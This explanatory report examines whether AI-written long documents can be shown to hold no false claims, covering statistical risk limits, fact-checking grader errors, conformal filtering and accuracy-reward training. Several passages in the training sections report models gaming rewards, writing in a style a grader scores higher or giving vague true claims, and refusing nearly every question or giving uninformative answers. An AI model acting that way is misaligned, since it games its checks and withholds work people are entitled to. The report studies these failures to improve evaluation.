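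The limit holds only if the test queries are a random sample of the queries the system will face in use. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary conversations to calculate an upper limit of 0.00078 for a model's median toxicity. The median exceeded this limit, at 0.00083, on queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They then adjusted the limit for the difference between the two kinds of query. The new limit, 0.015, held but was about 19 times the actual median.

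Chen and colleagues limit CVaR by filtering a model's answers. The model writes many answers to each of a set of sample prompts, and both people and a scoring program rate them for harm. For each cutoff on the program's score, the method finds the worst human rating among the answers to each prompt that would get through. It then picks the loosest cutoff at which the CVaR of those ratings, plus a margin for sampling error, stays within the target. In use, the model keeps writing answers until one meets the cutoff. People therefore need to rate only the sample, and the program's scores don't have to match theirs, though a poor match means the model must write more answers.

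In a test of LLaMA 2 7B, an older open model, on 10,000 prompts, toxicity stayed within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. But the ratings meant to represent human judgment came from a second program. The guarantee that toxicity stays within the target is also exact only as the number of sample prompts grows without limit.

This weakness matters in small samples. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on image and text classification, with 200 sample cases each. Each method was supposed to keep the CVaR over the worst 20% of cases below 0.4 in at least 90% of trials. The method of Chen and colleagues met this target in only about 84% of trials. Older methods succeeded in every trial, but they made the classifiers list many more labels than necessary, which typically kept the CVaR between 0.03 and 0.08, far below the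 limit. The paper's new method succeeded in 93% to 96% of trials, with a CVaR much closer to the limit.

None of these experiments measured false claims in long documents, where a limit on CVaR would be harder to obtain. Suppose 300 independent reports of 200 claims each contain no false claims. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of all such reports contain a false claim. But every claim in that 1% could be false, so the CVaR over the worst 5% of reports could be as high as 0.01/0.05 × 200, or 40 false claims per report. Lowering that limit to one false claim per report without further assumptions would require about 12,000 reports with no false claims.

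## Can automatic fact-checkers be trusted when every claim counts?

Checking 12,000 reports of 200 claims each requires 2.4 million verdicts. Few testers can pay people for that, so most tests of long documents rely on an automatic grader. These graders make mistakes, and one that measures average accuracy quite well can be nearly useless for identifying which documents contain no false claims.

### How small mistakes grow

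A grader raises a *false alarm* when it rejects a true claim. If it does so for 3% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts every claim in a document of 40 true claims is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. It therefore fails about 70% of such documents, even though they contain no errors.

If a grader accepts a fifth of false claims and never rejects a true one, a fifth of the documents with one false claim pass. If it also rejects 3% of true claims, only 6% of such documents pass at a length of 40 claims, because when the grader accepts the false claim, it usually rejects a true one elsewhere in the document. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citation in such a brief would find nothing wrong with it, and might still file the brief with the invented case *Harlow v. Pine County* in it.

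Vets have the same trouble when they test whole herds. Van Dijk (2013), in *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols*, calculates how often testing would wrongly flag at least one cow in a tuberculosis-free herd of 117, the average size of a British dairy herd. Published studies suggest that the usual skin test clears about 98% of healthy cows. At that rate, nine in ten herd tests would produce a false alarm. At the British government's figure of 99.9%, only one in ten would.

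Grader errors distort average accuracy less than the document failure rate, partly because their effect on average accuracy does not grow with document length. If 2% of claims are false, the grader described above rejects 80% of those and 3% of the true ones, or 4.5% of all claims. It therefore reports an accuracy of 95.5% instead of 98%, whether the documents have ten claims or a thousand. For 40-claim documents with independent errors, it reports a document failure rate of 84% instead of 55%.

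False alarms and misses also partly cancel in an average. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether items that models recommended were in a catalogue. It made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but they moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. Mistakes can also cancel between kinds of document. In *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the grader gave long answers an average F1@K score of 0.78, compared with 0.79 from human labels. But it scored biographies 0.16 too high and answers to another set of prompts 0.11 too low.

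The cancellation is exact when false claims make up this share of all claims:

break-even share = false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

For the example grader, the break-even share of false claims is 3/23, or 13%. A grader with fixed error rates overstates the claim error rate when the true share is below break-even and understates it when the share is above. It therefore makes very accurate systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. The two kinds of error cancel less in document verdicts, because as documents get longer, the grader wrongly fails more of the clean ones and wrongly passes fewer of the bad ones.

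### Correcting for known mistakes

A tester who knows how often the grader goes wrong can work backwards. Let *t* be the true share of false claims, *r* the share that the grader rejects, *a* its false-alarm rate and *b* its miss rate. The grader rejects most of the false claims and a few of the true ones:

*r* = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Solving for *t* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

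*t* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The example grader rejects 4.54% of claims, so *t* is (4.54 − 3)/(100 − 3 − 20), or 2%, which is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about *a* and *b*.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a grader that decided whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. The grader found 87.1% of the real matches and reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With those error rates, a measured match rate of 5% is corrected to about 2%, but a measured rate of 20% stays at 20% because the missed matches and false matches cancel out.

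The formula also works for whole documents if *a* is the share of clean documents that the grader fails and *b* is the share of bad ones that it passes. But the denominator becomes very small for long documents, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured rate. The table assumes the same grader and at most one false claim per document.

| Claims per document | Clean documents that fail | Bad documents that pass | Error in the corrected rate for each point of error in the measured rate |
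|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 1.7 points |
| 40 | 70% | 6% | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 26 points |

For single claims, the last figure is only 1.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the square of this factor, and that the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one.

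Small errors in estimating how often the grader rejects true claims do even more damage. Suppose 30% of 40-claim documents contain one false claim, and a tester believes that the grader rejects 3% of true claims. If the real figure is 2.5%, the corrected document failure rate is 8% instead of 30%. If it is 2%, the corrected rate is an impossible −19%. To know the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the tester would need to run the grader on about 4,500 claims that people have already found to be true. Average accuracy is less sensitive to this error. With a real false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it is 99.9% instead of 99.25%, though even that small difference leaves most of the false claims uncounted.

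Correcting for a grader's errors can produce impossible results. For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people had found only three items that were not in the catalogue, too few to estimate the grader's error rate, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. Correction also cannot recover defects from a grader that never reports any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer conversations in which an AI grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

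*Catching One in Five* also warns that a tester has to measure the grader's error rates for the same unit as the score. Calculating the false-alarm rate for documents from the rate for claims, as the table does, works only if the grader's mistakes are independent, and they may well cluster. If a search finds nothing about an obscure judge, for example, the grader may reject every true claim in the judge's biography. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between false alarms, a 3% false-alarm rate for claims fails 38% of clean 40-claim documents, compared with 70% if the mistakes were independent. A correction that assumed 70% would be far too large and would often give a negative answer. Clustered false alarms also look the same as clustered false claims, so some of the clustering that researchers have measured with automatic graders may come from the graders.

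A statistical model can allow for clustering, but its estimate may be imprecise. Scolamacchia, Handel and colleagues (2010), in *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*, tested about ten animals in most of 146 herds in Cameroon. At least one animal tested positive for Q fever in 85% of the herds. A model that allowed for test errors and differences between herds lowered this to 68%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 100%.

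A tester also cannot safely use error rates measured on one system to correct another system's scores. Fiedler had AI graders mark answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates from only one of them, a comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

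### How often graders are right

Zhao and colleagues built their own grader, BAFE, for their experiments on length. To test it, they had three people check 786 claims from biographies, using anything they could find on the internet. They then compared the people's majority verdict on each claim with the verdicts of three automatic graders.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
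|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against only one Wikipedia page per person. The page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejects a true claim that the film's page supports. OpenAI reported 75% agreement for the grader used for its GPT-5 figures.

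Newer graders reach about 90% accuracy. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews, and Wan and colleagues report 93% for classifying claims as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. These results are good for measuring an average, but at BAFE's 89%, a grader whose mistakes are independent would get every verdict right in only about 1% of 40-claim documents.

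An agreement rate also mixes false alarms with misses. Amatya, Setty and colleagues separate them in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They scored long answers with VeriScore, then two of them labelled 300 of the claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts.

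VeriScore matched the two annotators' joint verdict 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, and under all-or-nothing scoring a single rejection fails the whole document. These figures imply that VeriScore rejected roughly a fifth of the claims that both annotators found supported. The sample was deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims, so the share may differ in ordinary output. At anything near that rate, though, almost no document with 40 supported claims would pass.

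These figures are about whether the evidence found supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support, and the audit counted that label as correct. The results therefore depend on which evidence is used. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the Wikipedia article about each person, only two fifths of the supported claims were still supported. Measured accuracy fell by about 20 points, and models trained by two of the methods went from scoring below the untrained model to scoring above it.

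They also found that two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Averaging over many responses removes most of this variation, but the verdict on a single brief may depend on whether a particular run's list includes *Harlow*.

Human labels are also imperfect. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark of claims from AI research reports, experts' verdicts were 60.8% accurate after one round of checking and 90.9% accurate after three more. When an automatic grader disagrees with a human label, the grader may therefore be right.

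### Mistakes made before the judging

A grader can only judge the claims it has extracted. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four extraction methods on 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Their own method, Claimify, captured 88% of the checkable information, SAFE's captured 87%, and VeriScore's captured 56%. If false claims are as likely to be left out as true ones, a grader that uses VeriScore's method would miss 44% of the false claims. Average accuracy may hardly change, because the extracted claims are still a fair sample. But 44% of documents with one false claim would pass even if the grader judged every extracted claim correctly.

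Extraction can also add claims that are not in the document. About 1% of the claims extracted by Claimify and VeriScore did not follow from the text, compared with 3% for SAFE and 11% for a method called DnD. Even at 1%, if such mistakes are independent, about a third of 40-claim documents would yield at least one claim that their author never made.

Lost context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find that Smith opposes regulating health care, and the grader then rejects a claim that was true in its original context. Lost context can also lead the grader to accept a false claim. If a brief says that the court in *Harlow* required written notice, but the extracted claim is only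 that a court required written notice, a real case will support it and the grader will miss that *Harlow* is invented.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured the effect of missing context by adding it to each claim and searching again. For every method, roughly 5% of claims gained support and roughly 7% lost it. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of claims, they alone would cause 87% of 40-claim documents with no false claims to fail.

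| Extraction mistake | Effect on the claim error rate | Effect on the document failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving claims out | Small, if they are as accurate as the rest | Too low |
| Splitting or repeating a claim | Up or down, because the claim counts several times | None if the judging is perfect; otherwise too high, because each piece can raise a false alarm |
| Merging claims | Up or down, because several claims count once | None if one false part is enough for rejection; otherwise too low |
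| Losing context | Up or down | Up or down, but mostly up in long documents |
| Treating opinions or fragments as claims | Usually too high | Too high |

These mistakes are more common with some methods and texts than with others. Wan and colleagues found 39 problems in a list of 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one response, including opinions, repetitions and omissions. They blame much of this on working sentence by sentence, which hides repetition and makes it impossible to extract a claim that runs over two sentences. Their own method reads longer passages, but human annotators still had to add about two claims per response and remove one, leaving about 15 unchanged. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims, which found only one that misstated the response and another 13 that made no sense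 without their context.

### What helps, and what it costs

The cheapest remedy for false alarms is to recheck only the claims that the grader rejects. BAFE compares each claim with Wikipedia and searches the web only if Wikipedia doesn't support it, which is largely why it costs a seventh as much as SAFE. AgenticFinBench's two-stage audit saves searches in the same way. In a document of 40 true claims, a grader with a 3% false-alarm rate flags 1.2 on average, few enough for a person to look up.

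If the second check also rejects 3% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, only 3.5% of fully accurate 40-claim documents fail instead of 70%. If it repeats half of the first check's false alarms, 45% fail. The second check should therefore use different evidence, not just rerun the same model. Norwegian vets followed this principle when they tested pigs for influenza. *Occurrence and spread of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection in Norwegian pig herds* reports that they gave every positive sample a second kind of test, after which almost no healthy herd counted as infected.

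Rechecking flagged claims lets more false ones through. If each check misses a fifth of false claims, the two together miss 36%, because the second check can't recover the false claims that the first accepted, and it misses a fifth of the rest.

In another remedy from the study in Cameroon, Scolamacchia and colleagues counted a herd as infected only if at least two animals tested positive. For Q fever, this raised the share of healthy herds that the test would clear from 63% to 99%, and it missed few infected herds because Q fever usually spreads to several animals. The same rule would not work for documents, because a brief may contain only one invented case, which the rule would let through.

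A tester can also require contrary evidence before calling a claim false, so that a failed search doesn't condemn a true but obscure claim. But this requires a finer judgment, and when Wan and colleagues asked for the exact label, such as "refuted" or "conflicting evidence", agreement with people fell from 93% to 85%. The rule would also miss *Harlow*, which no source contradicts. For citations, a better rule is to look in an index that should contain every real case and treat absence from it as contrary evidence. This also works for drug names and company registrations, but not for most facts about a person's life.

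Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. By the design-effect formula, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

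Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so the models may share fewer mistakes when they look up a citation. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges choosing the better of two responses. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared mistakes.

That leaves human checking of a sample. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the sample directly and does not need the grader's error rates:

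estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate for all documents − grader's rate in the sample)

The weight *λ* is smaller when the grader predicts the human verdicts poorly. Suppose people read 100 of 2,000 documents and fail 25. The grader fails 70 of the same 100, and 74% of all 2,000. A *λ* of 1 adds the full 4-point difference to the human failure rate, giving an estimate of 29%, while a *λ* of 0.25 adds one point, giving 26%. If the grader is worthless, *λ* is close to zero and the tester still has a valid estimate from the 100 documents, though its margin of error is more than plus or minus 8 points. The people who read the sample should not see the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that displayed them, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement.

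Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, and at that rate reading 100 short documents costs about $400. Expert work is far more expensive, and *DeepFact* took over 400 hours of it to build. A better correction method can reduce this cost, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

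## Can a system be made to deliver documents with no false claim?

Developers can delete doubtful claims from a draft, train the model to make fewer false ones, or check certain claims against a reliable index. None of these methods brings the document failure rate to zero. Deletion comes closest to a guarantee because it can keep the failure rate below a chosen limit on average. However, meeting a strict limit may require deleting most of the text.

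### How conformal factuality works

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set that limit with *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses a system's past errors to bound its future ones. Suppose a law firm wants at most 10% of its AI-drafted briefs to contain a false claim. It has 19 earlier drafts by the same model, which serve as *calibration documents*. The method then has five steps:

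1. Split each of the 19 drafts into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score by some automatic method.
3. Have people check the claims, and record for each draft the highest score that any false claim received. A draft with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.
4. Sort the 19 values and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
5. Split and score each new draft in the same way, delete every claim whose score does not exceed the threshold, and join the rest into a text.

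Suppose the 18th smallest value is 0.81 and the 19th is 0.95. A new draft cites the invented case *Harlow v. Pine County* with a score of 0.35, so the firm deletes the citation. The firm also deletes citations to any real case that scores 0.81 or less.

The 18th value is the right one because the new draft makes 20. If all 20 come from the same source, the highest score of a false claim in the new draft is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. In 18 of those 20 positions it does not exceed the threshold, and the firm deletes every false claim. The chance of a clean document is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. For *n* calibration documents and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is:

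*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

A 5% limit would put the threshold at the largest of the 19 values. A 1% limit would require the 20th of 19 values, which does not exist, so the firm would have to delete everything. It would need at least 99 calibration documents to keep any text under a 1% limit.

The confidence scores don't have to be probabilities, and the guarantee holds even if they are random. Good scores only reduce the number of true claims removed. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same request and scoring each claim by how many of them contained it. Invented details tend to change from one answer to the next, while facts the model has learned tend to recur.

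### What the guarantee covers

In symbols, the guarantee is:

P(every claim left in the document is true) ≥ 1 − *α*

This method sets a limit on the document failure rate, which few others do. The limit relies on the labels people gave the calibration claims, so a false claim they accepted counts as true. It also holds on average, across both documents and the calibration sets the firm might have drawn.

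The second kind of averaging matters when the calibration set is small. With 19 documents, the failure rate averages 10% over many possible sets, but about 42% of sets produce a threshold with a true failure rate above 10%, and about one in twelve produces a rate above 20%. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation when they repeatedly split 50 labelled documents at random into calibration and test halves. The average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation was about nine percentage points. With a thousand calibration documents, a firm's true failure rate would usually be within two points of its target.

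The average over documents can hide large differences between topics. If half of the firm's briefs are about tax and half about shipping, failure rates of 2% and 18% average 10% and so satisfy a 10% limit. The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each topic, but each topic then needs its own calibration documents, at least nine for a 10% limit. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes two more flexible methods. Liu and Wu extend the guarantee to hold within given contexts. Cherian and colleagues let the guaranteed level vary between documents, so that a draft can keep more of its content under a weaker guarantee. A lawyer could then spend the most time checking the briefs with the weakest guarantees.

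### How much text survives

An empty document contains no false claim, so it satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee depends on this, because the method's last resort is to delete everything. If two of the firm's 19 calibration drafts contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the 18th smallest value is that score. No claim can exceed it, so every brief comes out blank.

Mohri and Hashimoto got much better results. They tested GPT-4's answers to three kinds of request, 50 of each, and labelled the claims themselves.

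| Task | Documents with no false claim before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The method removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it was not just blanking the hard biographies. From the biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, it removed his date and place of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary award, but it kept an accurate account of his career.

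Far more is lost under stricter limits, as Rehman and Yeh (2026) found with agents that search Wikipedia in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. The agent reads the results of its first search, then decides whether to search again, up to three searches in all. The filter deletes claims only after the agent has written its answer. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each of three standard sets and split each sample 100 times into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. The next table, calculated from their results for GPT-6 Luna, shows what happens to 100 questions.

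| Question set | Permitted failure rate | Answers with every claim supported | Answers with an unsupported claim | No answer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No filter | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 67 | 8 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The filter stayed within its error limit in every row. With a 5% limit on Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs contained no unsupported claim, but most of these were blank. The number of fully supported answers fell from 65 to 15. Among the answers that remained, 11% had an unsupported claim, more than twice the nominal limit. The overall rate was lower because it counted blank outputs as having no unsupported claims. The 11% is the relevant rate for someone who sees only the answers that get through.

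Part of the loss comes from the score, which Rehman and Yeh based on how closely a claim resembles the retrieved passages and how closely those passages match the search query. A false claim can resemble a passage on the same subject almost as closely as a true one does. TriviaQA answers lost almost nothing at a permitted failure rate of 20%, because they already met that rate before filtering.

Long documents may well lose more than these short answers did. The threshold depends on the most convincing false claim in each calibration draft, and a draft with many false claims is more likely to contain a very convincing one. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the best score ranked a true claim above a false one 80% of the time.

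For example, suppose the scores of false claims are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each true claim's score is the highest of four random numbers drawn evenly from that range. A true claim then also outscores a false one 80% of the time. If every draft contains one false claim, a 10% limit requires a threshold of 0.9, which keeps 34% of true claims. If every draft contains five, the threshold rises to 0.98 and keeps only 8%. Real scores can be distributed more favourably, as the biographies suggest, but a firm that wants fifty-claim briefs with no false claims needs either a very good score or drafts that already contain almost none.

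### Deleting a step from an argument

The method also assumes that each claim can stand without the others, which is reasonable for a biography but wrong for a proof or a legal argument. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem in which a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways, then sets the results equal. The filter deletes the second calculation because its score is low. Every remaining claim is true, but the argument is broken because the next step still sets "these" equal and the reader can no longer see where half of the equation came from.

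*Coherent factuality* requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To achieve this, GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and the filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. The threshold again comes from calibration documents but now applies to whole connected groups of claims. On competition mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and they retained at least 80% of the original claims.

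The Nebraska Supreme Court did something similar by hand when it struck two fictitious citations together with the arguments attached to them. A firm that filters briefs should do the same, because deleting *Harlow* but keeping the sentence "under that rule, the court has jurisdiction" leaves that sentence without authority. Even a true and coherent brief can be incomplete, because the filter may have removed its best argument.

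### When the documents change

The guarantee applies only to documents like those used for calibration. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch by setting thresholds with labelled GPT-4 answers, then filtering answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of documents with no false claim sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and it fell furthest for mathematics. Filtering with some scores still met the target but deleted many more true claims.

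Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new documents with plausible falsehoods. The share of clean documents dropped sharply as the falsehoods increased. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration documents restored the guarantee, but left many more documents empty. With too few, the results still missed the target. A firm would have to guess how many to add, because it doesn't know in advance how many convincing falsehoods next month's drafts will contain.

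Larger scoring models did not reliably help. A small model trained only to judge whether one text implies another matched or beat much larger language models that rated their confidence in each claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues also propose measures that an empty document can't satisfy. One is the share of documents that keep at least one claim. Another is the share of drafts with enough correct information to answer the question that still have enough after filtering.

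*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for one kind of change, a switch to a new model. The method starts with labelled outputs from an old model that is known to be safe enough. It weights each output by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it, which gives an estimate of the new model's risk without new labels. It then calculates how far the new model may depart from the old one and discards some of the new model's outputs to stay within that distance. The method doesn't help if the requests change, for example because the firm takes on a new field of law.

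In a test on medical questions, a related method limited the claim error rate, the expected share of false claims among those kept. Many answers could still contain a false claim. This limit was also mathematically harder to obtain than a limit on how many documents contain any false claim, because deleting a true claim raises the share of claims that are false, while deleting a claim never adds a false one to a document.

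### Training with an all-or-nothing reward

Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually reward factual accuracy by giving partial credit for each supported claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead reward each response only as a whole.

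The researchers took prompts from real conversations and saved up to ten web pages about each. During training, another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each response with the most relevant passages from those pages. The response earned a reward of 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. A separate penalty kept the trained model close to the original. The table compares this all-or-nothing reward with one based on VeriScore, which gives partial credit.

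| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality of open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Partial-credit reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts, but partial credit lowered the quality of open-ended answers much more. The model trained with it increasingly made claims that were true but vague or irrelevant. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly left out claims that were not correct.

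The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the all-or-nothing rule, because one reward checks a whole response for contradictions while the other checks whether each claim is supported. A closer comparison used the same grader but had it rate accuracy from 0 to 10. That reward also lowered quality, because the model learned to write in a style the grader scored higher.

Chen, Asai and colleagues do not report how many long answers contained no false claims. After training, 45.8% of the claims in the average biography were still false, so at least 45.8% of biographies must have contained a false claim, and the real figure was probably far higher. The reward was meant to produce documents with no false claims, but on this task the model was still far from doing so reliably.

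One weakness of the design is that a brief citing an invented case, such as *Harlow v. Pine County*, could earn the full reward because no source contradicts the case.

The model always earns a reward of 1 for saying "I don't know", but it earns 1 for an attempted answer only if that answer is right. The reward alone would therefore favour refusing every question the model has any doubt about, and only the penalty for departing from the original model prevents this. After training, the model declined 55% of the questions in one test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

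Even a smaller reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse nearly everything. KnowRL, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards alone, a model should expect a higher score from answering than from declining only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In every run that skipped a preparatory stage of training or used the published learning rate, the model ended up refusing nearly everything.

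An all-or-nothing reward can also fail to teach a model anything, because the training method compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them fail. Suppose a model writes eight 50-claim documents for each prompt and 5% of its claims are false. If errors are independent, all eight documents fail for about 53% of prompts. At a 1% error rate, this almost never happens. Like strict benchmarks, the strict reward is therefore better suited to a model that is already fairly accurate, while partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from.

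### What training does to the share of clean documents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured whole responses. They trained two small models with several rewards, including one that gave 1 only if a grader found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the response. For each question, they also wrote a checklist of what a good answer should cover and rewarded the models for covering it.

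| Model | Reward | Responses with every sentence supported | Coverage | Factual sentences per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Half all-or-nothing, half coverage | 26% | 48% | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Before training | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | All-or-nothing | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
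| DeepSeek 8B | Half all-or-nothing, half coverage | 50% | 46% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Coverage only | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |

The all-or-nothing reward doubled the share of fully supported responses for Qwen and more than doubled it for DeepSeek, but it also made both models' responses shorter. If errors were independent and equally common before and after training, cutting DeepSeek's responses from 19.4 sentences to 8.6 would by itself have raised the fully supported share from 21% to about 50%, so brevity could account for almost all of its gain. The same calculation for Qwen gives 32%, so some of its gain probably came from more accurate sentences. These are rough estimates, because the figures are averages over four quite different tests.

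With the mixed reward, DeepSeek kept nearly all of the gain in clean responses and covered more than it had before training. Its responses were almost as long as before, so its sentences must have become more accurate. For Qwen, the same reward raised the share of clean responses only from 21% to 26%. Because these two small models gave such different results, a developer would have to try the mixed reward to know what it does.

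The strict reward also harmed other abilities. DeepSeek's success rate on a test of following detailed requirements fell from 6.4% to 1.7%, and Qwen's fell from 12.6% to 9.0%. Qwen's win rate in creative writing comparisons fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. Chen, Asai and colleagues found almost no loss of skill with a similar reward, but their grader penalised only contradictions and they tested different skills, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

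On one of the four tests, which asked for biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero regardless of the reward used in training. Training can teach a model to leave out details it hasn't learned, but these small models still had too little knowledge, or left out too little, to write a biography in which every claim was supported.

A later comparison also casts doubt on the advantage of the all-or-nothing reward. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with the reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues and with the VeriScore reward, then scored them with F1@K, which accounts for both accuracy and the number of supported claims.

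| Model | Before training | Partial-credit reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards performed about equally, and neither helped the smaller Qwen models. F1@K can understate the benefit of fewer false claims, but it would still have shown a gain like the one in the original experiment. There, biographies went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6, which would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51 with *K* set at 20. For Qwen3-8B's biographies it rose from 0.399 to 0.401, and for Qwen3-4B's it fell. Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method and may have tuned these rewards less carefully, but the original gain evidently depends on details of the training.

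Rewards averaged over claims have not performed better. Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from a model trained with such a reward contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. When they applied all five of their training methods to the same model, none made it significantly better overall. They did not test the all-or-nothing reward.

### Leaving out doubtful claims and looking up citations

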